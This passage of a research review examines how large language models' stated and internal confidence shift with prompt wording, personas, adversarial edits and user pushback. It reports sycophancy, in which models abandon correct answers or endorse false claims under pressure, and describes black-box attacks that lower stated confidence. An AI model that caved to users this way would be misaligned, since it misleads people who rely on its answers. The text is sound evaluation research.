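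The score of 0.986 is less impressive than it looks, because the request for confidence stayed the same in that test. A model that gave the same answer to two prompts then received almost the same request. Xia and colleagues also compared only prompts that led to equivalent answers, which excluded 36% of the prompts on PopQA and 14% on SciQ. A model that names a different director when "answer the question" becomes "provide an answer to the question" is presumably unsure, so its confidence should be low under both prompts. On PopQA, stated confidence had a robustness score of 0.98 but an average ECE of 0.61. The models were steady mainly because they were highly confident whether or not they were right.

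An average this high can also hide extreme cases. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but it stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five. Its robustness on that question was 0.5, the lowest possible score, since values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. A model that did this on 3% of questions and kept the same confidence across instructions on the rest would still average 0.985.

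Choosing a confidence measure for its robustness can mean choosing the worse one. On PopQA, P(True) varied more with the wording than stated confidence did, with a robustness of 0.93. But it also changed more when the answer changed (a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.07), and it separated right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.66). Across all the models and measures that Xia and colleagues tested, higher robustness tended to go with lower sensitivity.

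### Approval, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Zhang and colleagues changed the tone of the prompt but kept the request the same. As a baseline, they first measured how closely models' stated confidence followed their internal confidence. They tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, 16 pretrained and 14 with chat training. On eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to the option it picked.

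Across individual questions, the average correlation between the ratings and the probabilities was only 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. One measure therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. This is the correlation that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. When the ratings and probabilities were first averaged over questions for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. But most of that reflects a difference between types of model, since chat models tend to have both higher ratings and higher probabilities. Among chat models alone, the correlation between the averages was approximately zero.

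Ratings and token probabilities can correlate weakly even if both derive from the same underlying certainty, because measures that hardly vary leave little to correlate. Many of the smaller pretrained models rated almost everything 8 or 10, and the larger chat models had token probabilities close to 1 on most questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models with more varied ratings tended to show higher correlations, although their ratings were further from the token probabilities in value. They describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" that reduces many internal states to a few scores.

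Chat training did not clearly help. Chat models had a slightly higher average correlation than their pretrained counterparts (0.17 against 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance), but their ECE was worse (0.29 against 0.19).

The results also varied by task. Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation between the ratings and semantic entropy on two more tasks with free-form answers. Across ten chat models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA and from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage.

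Even weakly aligned confidence ratings can help in choosing between answers. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question. The most common answer was right 73% of the time, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence raised this to 78%.

The test of tone added a short remark before the question. Some remarks praised the model ("Your last answer was perfect"), some insulted it, and some were nonsense, such as a claim that square circles can run faster than triangles. A fourth version asked the model to match its confidence to its token probabilities. The table gives averages over eight tasks and the pretrained versions of three small models, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1.

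| Addition to the prompt | Average rating (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Request to match token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Approval, criticism and nonsense all raised the ratings. If the models had taken the remarks as information about their ability, criticism should have lowered their confidence. Nonsense raised the ratings 60% as much as approval did, so much of the effect seems to come from having any extra text before the question. Approval raised them 0.15 points more than nonsense, but Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of remark only with the original prompt, so that difference may be noise.

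The increases are small, equivalent to two to four percentage points. More seriously, approval and criticism roughly halved the correlation between the ratings and the model's token probabilities. A developer who monitored only the average rating would see almost no change and miss this loss. Some of the loss may occur because ratings have less room to vary as they approach 10. The results don't include accuracy after each kind of remark, so they can't show whether calibration got worse.

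The request to match token probabilities had no significant effect on either measure. Determining whether a model has any access to its own probabilities would require studies of its hidden states.

These results may not carry over to chat models. A pretrained model continues a document, and an odd sentence at the top changes what kind of document it appears to be. Chat models have learned to treat such sentences as remarks from a user, which could make them respond less to nonsense and more to criticism. General criticism of an earlier answer is also milder than a user contradicting the current answer, which later experiments test.

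Zhang and colleagues found a more direct example of a surface cue, in which the confidence ratings in a prompt's worked examples influenced the model's own ratings. Each example showed a different question with an answer and a confidence rating. When two examples had identical ratings, the model's ratings bunched together, and when an example had a very high rating, the model mostly gave 8 to 10. Example ratings that were close but not identical, such as 5 and 6, worked best.

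Surface cues may also affect internal confidence. On a task that asked for the humorous misspelling of a film or band name, the models were often wrong, yet their confidence ratings followed their token probabilities unusually closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have depended on how familiar the names looked. If so, stated and internal confidence agreed because both reflected a cue that had little to do with the right answer.

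### Phrases in the prompt and in the reasoning

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, an early study of confident language in prompts, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) measured accuracy instead of stated confidence. They added 50 expressions of certainty or uncertainty to trivia questions, so that a model had to complete a text such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". GPT-3 was less accurate after expressions of certainty, answering correctly 40% of the time across four datasets, compared with 47% after expressions of uncertainty. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

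Accuracy was lowest after expressions that presuppose the answer is true. GPT-3 named the right capital city only 14% of the time after "We realize it's", but it answered all the same questions correctly after many of the other expressions.

To explain why accuracy was higher after hedges than after assertive openings, Zhou and colleagues examined a popular training dataset. In its text from question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers, while expressions of certainty tended to appear in questions. A model that had learned this pattern would treat "I think it's" as a sign that an answer would follow, so the phrase would affect the output without indicating how sure the model was. The accuracy gap was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82% on TriviaQA after hedges and 79% after assertive openings, compared with 47% and 39% for GPT-3.

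This history matters for any test that makes a model sound more or less sure, because if the change in wording also changes the model's accuracy, the right level of confidence changes too.

Models now write long reasoning before they answer, and phrases in that reasoning can also influence their confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, studied this in five reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, using 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They let each model write its reasoning, added the words "So, the answer is", and measured the probability of the option it chose. Their main results therefore concern internal confidence rather than a number the model stated.

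They then used a regression to find which sequences of one to five words predicted high or low confidence. For a version of Qwen trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, "perhaps" and "really stuck" predicted low confidence. But several sequences containing "wait" or "hmm" predicted high confidence, even though they sound hesitant. Developers sometimes insert these words to make a model reason for longer. Human signs of doubt such as "I am unsure" were not among the influential phrases, and phrases that predicted confidence were often poor predictors of accuracy.

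A regression can't show whether a phrase changes confidence or just appears in questions where confidence is already low. The low-confidence list also included "Pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream", which indicate a type of mathematics problem rather than a tone. Some of the listed sequences occurred only two or three times in the dataset.

To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues took the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence in each model. They told the model either to avoid these phrases (suppression) or to use them (injection) while reasoning.

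| Model | ECE: original | ECE: suppression | ECE: injection | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: suppression | Accuracy: injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 76% | 83% | 82% |
| Nemotron | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| GPT-oss | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 78% | 80% | 79% |
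| Qwen2.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 66% | 65% | 25% |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that suppression reduced overconfidence and injection increased it. Their results broadly support the first claim but not the second. ECE fell in six of the seven models after suppression, and it also fell in five of those six after injection. Since opposite instructions had the same effect in these five models, the most likely cause is something the two conditions share, such as an extra instruction that mentions the model's wording.

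Phi-4 mini is the clearest case. After injection, its accuracy was about 25% and its ECE about 0.13. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence was at most 38%. Before injection, it was about 94% if the model was overconfident throughout. Both confidence and accuracy fell sharply after the injection of phrases that were supposed to raise the model's confidence.

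Changes in accuracy also make the suppression results harder to interpret. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27%, close to guessing, to 50%. That increase alone would lower an overconfident model's ECE by more than the observed drop. Phi-4 mini gives better evidence, because suppression halved its ECE while its accuracy stayed almost the same. Its AUROC also rose from 0.51 to 0.71.

Ozaki and colleagues ran a cleaner test by making the phrases less likely, or impossible, as the model generated its reasoning, without adding anything to the prompt. Mildly penalizing the phrases lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in several models and mostly preserved accuracy. Banning them completely did not reliably improve calibration, and it substantially reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy.

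They also tested the phrases' effect on unfamiliar datasets, identifying the phrases on three datasets and suppressing them on the other two. ECE fell in all five models. It fell most in Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 mini, but their AUROC also fell, by 0.16 and 0.18, so their confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments show that changing how a model words its reasoning can change its internal confidence, but not that particular phrases reliably push confidence in one direction. This matters for faithfulness because if internal confidence depends on incidental wording, a faithful statement of it must too. Models trained with RLCR also write out their reasoning before stating a number, so wording could affect their stated confidence as well, although Ozaki and colleagues did not test such models.

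### Personas

Developers often give a chatbot a persona, such as a senior doctor or a cheerful shop assistant. The persona can change how sure the chatbot sounds in several ways, only some of which are errors.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on half of its answers and 60% on the other half, and is right at those rates. A developer then tells it to play a blunt expert. If it drops phrases such as "I think" but gives the same answers and numbers, its calibration is unchanged. If it gives the same answers but now states 95% and 85%, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20, while its AUROC stays the same. If the developer instead tells it to play a novice and it gets only half the questions right, stating 50% confidence would be well calibrated.

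Style still matters when the model gives no number, because readers then have only the wording to judge confidence by. An expert persona that removes the hedges from uncertain answers makes them less faithful to the model's internal confidence. A useful test therefore has to record the model's answers, its stated confidence or hedges, and its internal confidence, with and without the persona.

There is little direct experimental evidence on expert, novice or assertive personas. Zhang and colleagues came close with remarks that told the model "You are a genius" or that it knew nothing about logic, reasoning, maths or grammar. A model that adopted these descriptions as roles should have become more confident after the first and less confident after the second. But both groups of remarks that included them raised confidence. The published averages also cover comments about earlier answers, so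 the separate effects of these two remarks are unknown.

The "I'm certain it's" prompts from Zhou and colleagues resemble an assertive persona because they made GPT-3's answers sound certain, and its accuracy fell. If an assertive persona raised stated confidence while lowering accuracy, each change would worsen calibration, but no experiment here measured both.

In newer chat models, a persona can change more than the style of an answer. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. In one condition, the model answered in English while playing a native speaker of another language, such as Korean. In the other, it received and answered the question in that language, and the researchers translated its answer into English.

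The persona answers used warmer and more positive words, but their advice was less concrete and took less account of the other person's feelings. When the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach, they favoured confrontation more often with a persona than without one.

The two conditions also differed in the language of the question and in whether the answer was translated, so the persona isn't the only possible cause. Calibration can't be measured on questions like these because they have no correct answer. Even so, researchers can't assume that a persona changes only the tone of a model's answers, so they need to measure accuracy again under each persona.

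### Deliberate attacks

The changes so far were incidental, but an attacker can search for the most damaging ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far such a search could lower a model's stated confidence. Their attacks were black-box, meaning they used only the model's written output. They made small edits to the question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or a worked example. These edits, such as synonyms, typos and missing or swapped words, were meant to preserve the meaning.

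Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, and some were repeated on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all ordinary chat models. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning, and the prompts asked for confidence in up to four ways. The table shows the average effects of one type of attack, which replaced, swapped or removed words.

| Models | Text edited | Average drop in confidence (points) | Share of questions with a drop | Correct answers that changed |
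|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | Question | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | System prompt | 11.2 | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | Worked example | 9.0 | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Question | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | Question | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% |

Confidence typically dropped by about 5 to 11 points, and it did not drop on more than half of the questions. When it did, the average drop was 11 to 25 points. The results for system prompts and worked examples cover only the two most robust ways of asking for confidence, so the measured gap between them and the results for edited questions is probably smaller than the true gap.

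Obadinma and Zhu also report much larger effects, with average confidence falling by up to 30% and up to 100% of correct answers changing, but these are maxima from single settings. The largest drop in confidence, 29.5 points, came from a different type of attack, which added a reusable string of words to the system prompt. It occurred with Llama 3 8B on one dataset, when the model reasoned before answering. Averaged over all datasets and ways of asking, these strings lowered the model's confidence by 10.3 points.

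In one of the settings that reached 100%, Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step on TruthfulQA, and typos changed every answer that had originally been correct. The percentages reported for that setting are consistent with only seven correct answers among 200 questions. Changing all seven is a real failure, but it doesn't mean an attacker could change any answer at will.

When Obadinma and Zhu replaced the optimised strings in Llama 3 8B's system prompt with random tokens, the model's stated confidence fell by only 0.3 points on average, so the optimisation caused almost all of the effect on confidence. But the random tokens still changed 45% of the correct answers, compared with 56% for the optimised strings.

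Confidence can also be too steady, as in that result, where meaningless text changed nearly half of a model's correct answers but left its confidence where it was. Confidence was also too steady in a preliminary test in which Obadinma and Zhu used existing adversarial examples, designed to make models misjudge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The examples reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by 5% at most. Obadinma and Zhu describe this as robustness, but a calibrated model would have lowered its confidence as its accuracy fell.

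Some of the drops in confidence in the main attacks may likewise be justified. Removing a word can make a question harder to understand, and lower confidence may be reasonable when the model changes its answer. The averages for the attacks include questions where the model's answer changed, so they may mix justified drops with unjustified ones. A drop can also bring an overconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy. For example, in the TruthfulQA setting with seven correct answers, Llama 3 8B had an average confidence of 87% before the attack.

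The search looks for edits that lower confidence, so its results are biased towards drops. Any model whose stated confidence varies with wording will occasionally give a lower number, and an attacker who tries enough edits will find those cases. The results therefore show that an attacker can lower confidence, but not that edits usually do so. They also don't show how easily an attacker could raise confidence, which would be more dangerous for a user who relies on the answer.

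Confidence that started lower was easier to reduce. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer and confidence directly on TruthfulQA, its average confidence was 94%, and word-level edits lowered it by less than one percentage point. When it broke the problem into steps and rated each one, its average confidence was 69%, and the same kind of edits lowered it by ten points. A model that states about 95% confidence for every question is hard to attack only because its confidence carries so little information.

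Existing defences offered little protection. Obadinma and Zhu found that the commonly used ones were largely ineffective or counterproductive.

None of these attacks targeted a confidence-trained model, and such training could make a model's stated confidence either easier or harder to shift. Successful training makes a model use more of the confidence scale, and the results for GPT-3.5 suggest that numbers in the middle of the scale move more easily. But a model that had learned to judge its own answers should be less affected by a typo. Running the same attacks on one model before and after confidence training would help show which effect is stronger, if the experimenters also tracked whether its answers changed.

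## Experiments with users who push back

Pushback (a message that questions or contradicts the model's answer) can contain useful information, unlike a typo or a compliment, because the user may know something the model doesn't.

In most experiments, a model answers a question and the researchers record its stated or internal confidence. The user then makes a scripted objection, and the model answers again. The researchers check both answers against the answer key and measure how much the model's confidence changed. More careful studies add a control in which the user asks again without objecting, because some answers change even without an objection.

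Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70% confidence each time. After the user objects, it changes 20 correct answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong answers to correct ones. Accuracy is now 60%, so if the model still states 70% confidence, its expected calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.10. Many studies would report only a "flip rate" of 30%. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises this measure because it counts corrections together with capitulations, in which a model gives up a correct answer.

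The models in these experiments are ordinary chat models unless otherwise noted.

### "Are you sure?"

Early work mostly counted changed answers. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues replied to models' answers with challenges such as "Are you sure?". Models reversed about 46% of their answers and average accuracy fell by 17%, according to the summary in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). Around the same time, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in several chatbots. Sycophancy means moving towards a user's view because the user holds it, more than the evidence in the message warrants. Sharma's team traced it partly to the human ratings used in training, which sometimes favoured agreeable answers over accurate ones.

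Newer models differ widely in how they respond to pushback. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four of them "Are you sure?" after each of 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 correct answers to 174 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 131 to 132, but GPT-5.2 dropped from 133 to 67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy, so a model's accuracy on first answers doesn't reliably predict its accuracy after a challenge.

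Models usually change their answers more often when a user makes a false claim than when the user asks a question. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15–34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up a correct judgement in 18% of trials when the user asserted something false.

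### Separating the objection from the answer

A user who says "No, it was Edward Hopper" both objects to the model's answer and supplies another. Tran (2026) tested these separately in *Not One Belief*. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which answered 119 of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran kept those first answers fixed and varied only the user's next message.

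| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% | −0.10 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | 57% | −0.10 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 | 30% | −0.16 |
| Gives the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83% | −0.08 |
| Objects, gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 85% | −0.15 |
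| Gives a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 22% | −0.14 |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 45% | −0.17 |

The model corrected most of its errors when the user supplied the correct answer, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. It corrected almost none when the user asked again or agreed with it. Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer supplied, not the user's stance.

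That holds when wrong answers are corrected, but not when correct answers are lost. Qwen2.5-7B lost 71 correct answers when the user objected without offering an alternative, almost as many as when the user simply gave a wrong answer. The objection seems to have made the model's answers less stable without steering it toward any particular one. Combining an objection with a wrong answer caused fewer losses than either alone, which Tran doesn't explain. Most of the losses recorded after a user supplied the *correct* answer are not real, since Tran attributes at least 80% of them to the automatic scoring.

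The effect of supplied answers is the best-supported finding in the study. It held across 27 everyday rewordings of the messages, models from several families, and different datasets. Models corrected many errors when the user wrote "I think it's" followed by the correct answer, but few when the user wrote "I think you might be off". In the combinations Tran lists, supplying the correct answer with an objection fixed between 48 and 116 answers out of 200, while asking again fixed between 0 and 11.

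Some of these repair counts are too high because the scoring gave credit for any mention of the correct answer. Mistral 7B sometimes mentioned that answer only to reject it, and excluding those cases lowers its TriviaQA count from 49 to 39.

Models can be selective about which of a user's answers they accept. On TriviaQA, Microsoft's Phi-4 corrected 50 wrong answers when the user gave the right one, but gave up only eight correct answers when the user gave a wrong one.

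#### Errors that survive

Tran then tried to correct the 81 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice. Repeating the question up to the tenth turn fixed three. Starting a fresh chat fixed none, but Tran always took the model's most probable next token, so the same question would almost certainly produce the same answer. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the phrasing.

Two preregistered replications covered four models. When user messages didn't contain an answer, none of them led a model to correct 15% or more of its errors, the threshold Tran had set in advance. Under an alternative scoring, one such message led Llama-3-8B to correct exactly 15%.

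Retrieved evidence worked in much the same way. Tran gave the models one sentence from documents linked to each question. Sentences containing the answer corrected 67–76% of persistent errors, compared with 2–12% for sentences without it. When the models' original answers had been correct, sentences without the answer lowered accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model.

Qwen2.5-7B corrected no answers when offered the option to abstain, but its abstentions gave some information about correctness. The model abstained on 94% of the answers it had got wrong twice and on 62% of those it had got right twice. That left about 5 wrong answers and 43 right ones, which raised accuracy among the remaining answers from 58% to about 90% but lost well over half of the correct answers.

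### Four measures of confidence in one conversation

Tran also measured the model's confidence in four ways after each answer. The first two were stated confidence and P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true. The third, sequence likelihood, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens so that longer answers aren't penalised. The fourth was a probe, a simple classifier that Tran fitted to the model's hidden states to predict whether first answers were correct and then left unchanged.

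The table gives the average change from the first answer to the second for Qwen2.5-7B.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects, gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

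Suppose a user asks who painted *Nighthawks*, and the model wrongly says Norman Rockwell, then repeats that answer when asked again. If it behaves like the average, its stated confidence falls by 10 points while its sequence likelihood rises by 14. For errors that the model repeated when asked again, P(True) barely changed (+0.01) and the probe's output rose by 0.38. A reader would conclude from the probe that the model had become surer, but from its stated confidence that it had become less sure.

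When the user said the answer was wrong and named another, such as Edward Hopper, and the model switched to it, P(True) rose by 0.15 and the probe's score rose by 0.64. But stated confidence fell by 15 points on average after this type of message, although accuracy rose from 60% to 85%.

If the model had started with Hopper and the user had talked it into Rockwell, P(True) would have dropped by about 0.85. When the user persuaded the model to adopt a wrong answer, the model still gave that answer very little chance of being true.

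#### What happened to stated confidence

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell even when the user said "Yes, that's correct". Tran links the fall to the number of turns, but the wording of the request to answer again also seems to matter. Confidence fell by 0.10 after the standard request, which told the model not to change its answer "unless you are sure you were wrong". It fell by 0.01 in equally long conversations where the request was just "Again, briefly".

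The fall was also specific to Qwen2.5-7B, appearing on all six of its datasets and in no other model family. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages in the table above, and the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident when the user agreed. Tran set aside the numbers from Llama-3-8B because they clustered at zero, and most of those from Qwen3-8B were unreadable.

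*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a small test of newer models, also found little drift in stated confidence over five turns without pushback. Confidence fell by about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed almost flat for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On factual questions, confidence was already at 98–100% for all three models, so it had little room to rise.

The finding that the probe's score rises on persistent errors held up only slightly better. The rise first appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but the probe was scoring questions it had been fitted on. On new questions, the finding held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models. The disagreement between the measures did carry over to new questions. Neither of Tran's two preregistered hypotheses about confidence was supported. One predicted that stated confidence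 would rise under persuasion, but it fell, and the result for the other was inconclusive. The comparison of the four measures is therefore exploratory.

#### Which measure still separates right from wrong

Whether calibration seems to get better or worse also depends on the measure. Tran calculated ECE and AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the user objected and gave a wrong answer.

| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
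|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Probe, new questions | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

P(True) came through the objection best. Sequence likelihood and the probe lost most of their ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Tran warns against reading the apparent improvement in stated confidence as a real one. Stated confidence averaged 28% when accuracy was 59%, and 10% when accuracy was 44%, so it remained about 30 points below accuracy. The rise in AUROC could mean that the model stated especially low confidence in answers it had just taken from the user, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

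These averages are also strange, because most chat models state high confidence on almost any question. An average of 10% may mean that the prompt or the output format confused the model.

### Calibration after persuasion

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured calibration at each turn with ECE@T, the ordinary ECE calculated only on the answers given at turn T. They replied to each first answer with a message using a randomly chosen persuasive strategy. The table shows how the ECE of stated confidence changed from the first turn to the second.

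| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.47 |

Calibration got worse in eight of the nine cases, and by about 11 points on average across all nine. The models did not necessarily become more confident, because calibration also worsens when accuracy falls and stated confidence stays the same. A calibrated model would have lowered its confidence in the answers it had just changed.

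Tran also tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, but there the ECE of its stated confidence *fell* after persuasion. The two studies used different persuasive messages and different ways of judging answers. Tran's version of the model also initially stated confidences far below its accuracy, so a loss of accuracy did not automatically widen the gap. Even the direction of the change evidently depends on the set-up when the model and dataset are the same.

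#### Confidence that rises as the answer turns wrong

Zhang, Li and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in sequence likelihood. In an average of 23.7% of the Llama 3.1 8B conversations where this measure rose, the model had changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so an operator who took the rise as reassurance would have been misled.

Tran's explanation is that sequence likelihood partly reflects fluency. Once an answer has appeared in a conversation, a repeat is easy to predict, so the model gives its tokens high probabilities whether or not the answer is true.

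Zhang, Li and colleagues found further support for this when they scored the models' later answers against the original question alone, without the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this reduced the ECE of sequence likelihood at the second turn from 0.26 to 0.08, so most of the loss of calibration came from the conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the ECE only from 0.33 to 0.25, because the measure had been poorly calibrated from the start.

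#### The proposed repair

Their own remedy, MTCal, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to read a confidence from its hidden states:

1. At each turn, sort the answers into bins by sequence likelihood.
2. Calculate the accuracy of each bin.
3. Train the network to output the accuracy of the bin that an answer belongs to.

After persuasion, MTCal's ECE was between 0.02 and 0.09 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It worked nearly as well on SciQ and Natural Questions when trained only on TriviaQA.

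The Brier score improved less. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the score over all turns was 0.20 with MTCal and 0.22 with plain sequence likelihood. A network that learned only the average accuracy at each turn would also have a very low ECE@T, and the main comparison doesn't include AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The better calibration may therefore come largely from matching confidence to the average accuracy at each turn.

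A companion method, ConfChat, uses this confidence as the model generates its answer. It scores each candidate token by a weighted average of the token's probability and MTCal's confidence, then adds the scores from the first turn. This pulls the model back towards an initial answer in which it was confident. Accuracy stayed relatively stable across turns for Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 1.3% on average even at the first turn.

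Neither method changes the model's stated confidence, so a user who asks "How sure are you?" would get the same poorly calibrated number. Developers can use MTCal only on models whose hidden states they can access.

### Authority, emotion and other kinds of pressure

Pressure can also come from a claim of expertise, an appeal to other people's opinions or a plea not to hurt someone's feelings. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions with and without a false claim from a supposed expert, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct." The claim came with the question rather than after the model's answer, so this is not strictly pushback.

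The main measure is how often a model gave the wrong answer the user had asserted. The model would have given some of those answers even if the user had not asserted them, so the last column excludes them.

| Model | Accuracy without → with the claim | Gave the asserted answer | Switched to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2% → 92.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% → 76.0% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% → 83.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
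| GPT-4 | 72.1% → 18.4% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.0% → 3.5% | 94.0% | 76.3% |

Of the 47 times GPT-5 appeared to give in, 35 were errors it also made without pressure. The older GPT-4 gave in most of the time, and its internal confidence changed along with its answers. On average, the probability it gave to the asserted wrong option rose by 0.69, and that of the correct option fell by 0.51. For GPT-4.1, the changes were only 0.02 and 0.01. PARROT has no confidence figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no clear ones for GPT-5.

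Vulnerability also varied by subject. GPT-4 followed the false claim on 94% of questions about international law but on 43% of those about elementary mathematics. Celebi and colleagues suggest that models conform most where they are least certain. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* offers some support, finding that a mild opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was close to undecided. Even so, in the most affected models, about half of the changes occurred on questions where the model was certain.

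PARROT doesn't show that authority caused the effect, because it never tests the same false claim without the expert's credentials. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared users who described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. Their stated level changed any given model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4%, while an unsupported opinion alone led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time. Agreement may therefore depend much more on the claim itself than on who makes it.

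#### Students who want to be right

A tutor has to correct mistakes without discouraging the student, so there is a particular risk that it will back down to be polite. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 252 misconceptions from six subjects. A simulated student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student then applied one of three kinds of pressure. The table shows how often the model's next reply endorsed or blurred the misconception.

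| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Emotional ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced jargon from the wrong context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way in about 14% of conversations overall, but under different pressures. GPT-5.2 was little affected by how assertive the student sounded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most vulnerable to jargon from the least assertive students, giving way in 27.0% of those conversations.

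The measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 replies on which the two judges disagreed and labelled 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found ten of them sycophantic. If that share held for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%, although 98 cases give only a rough estimate.

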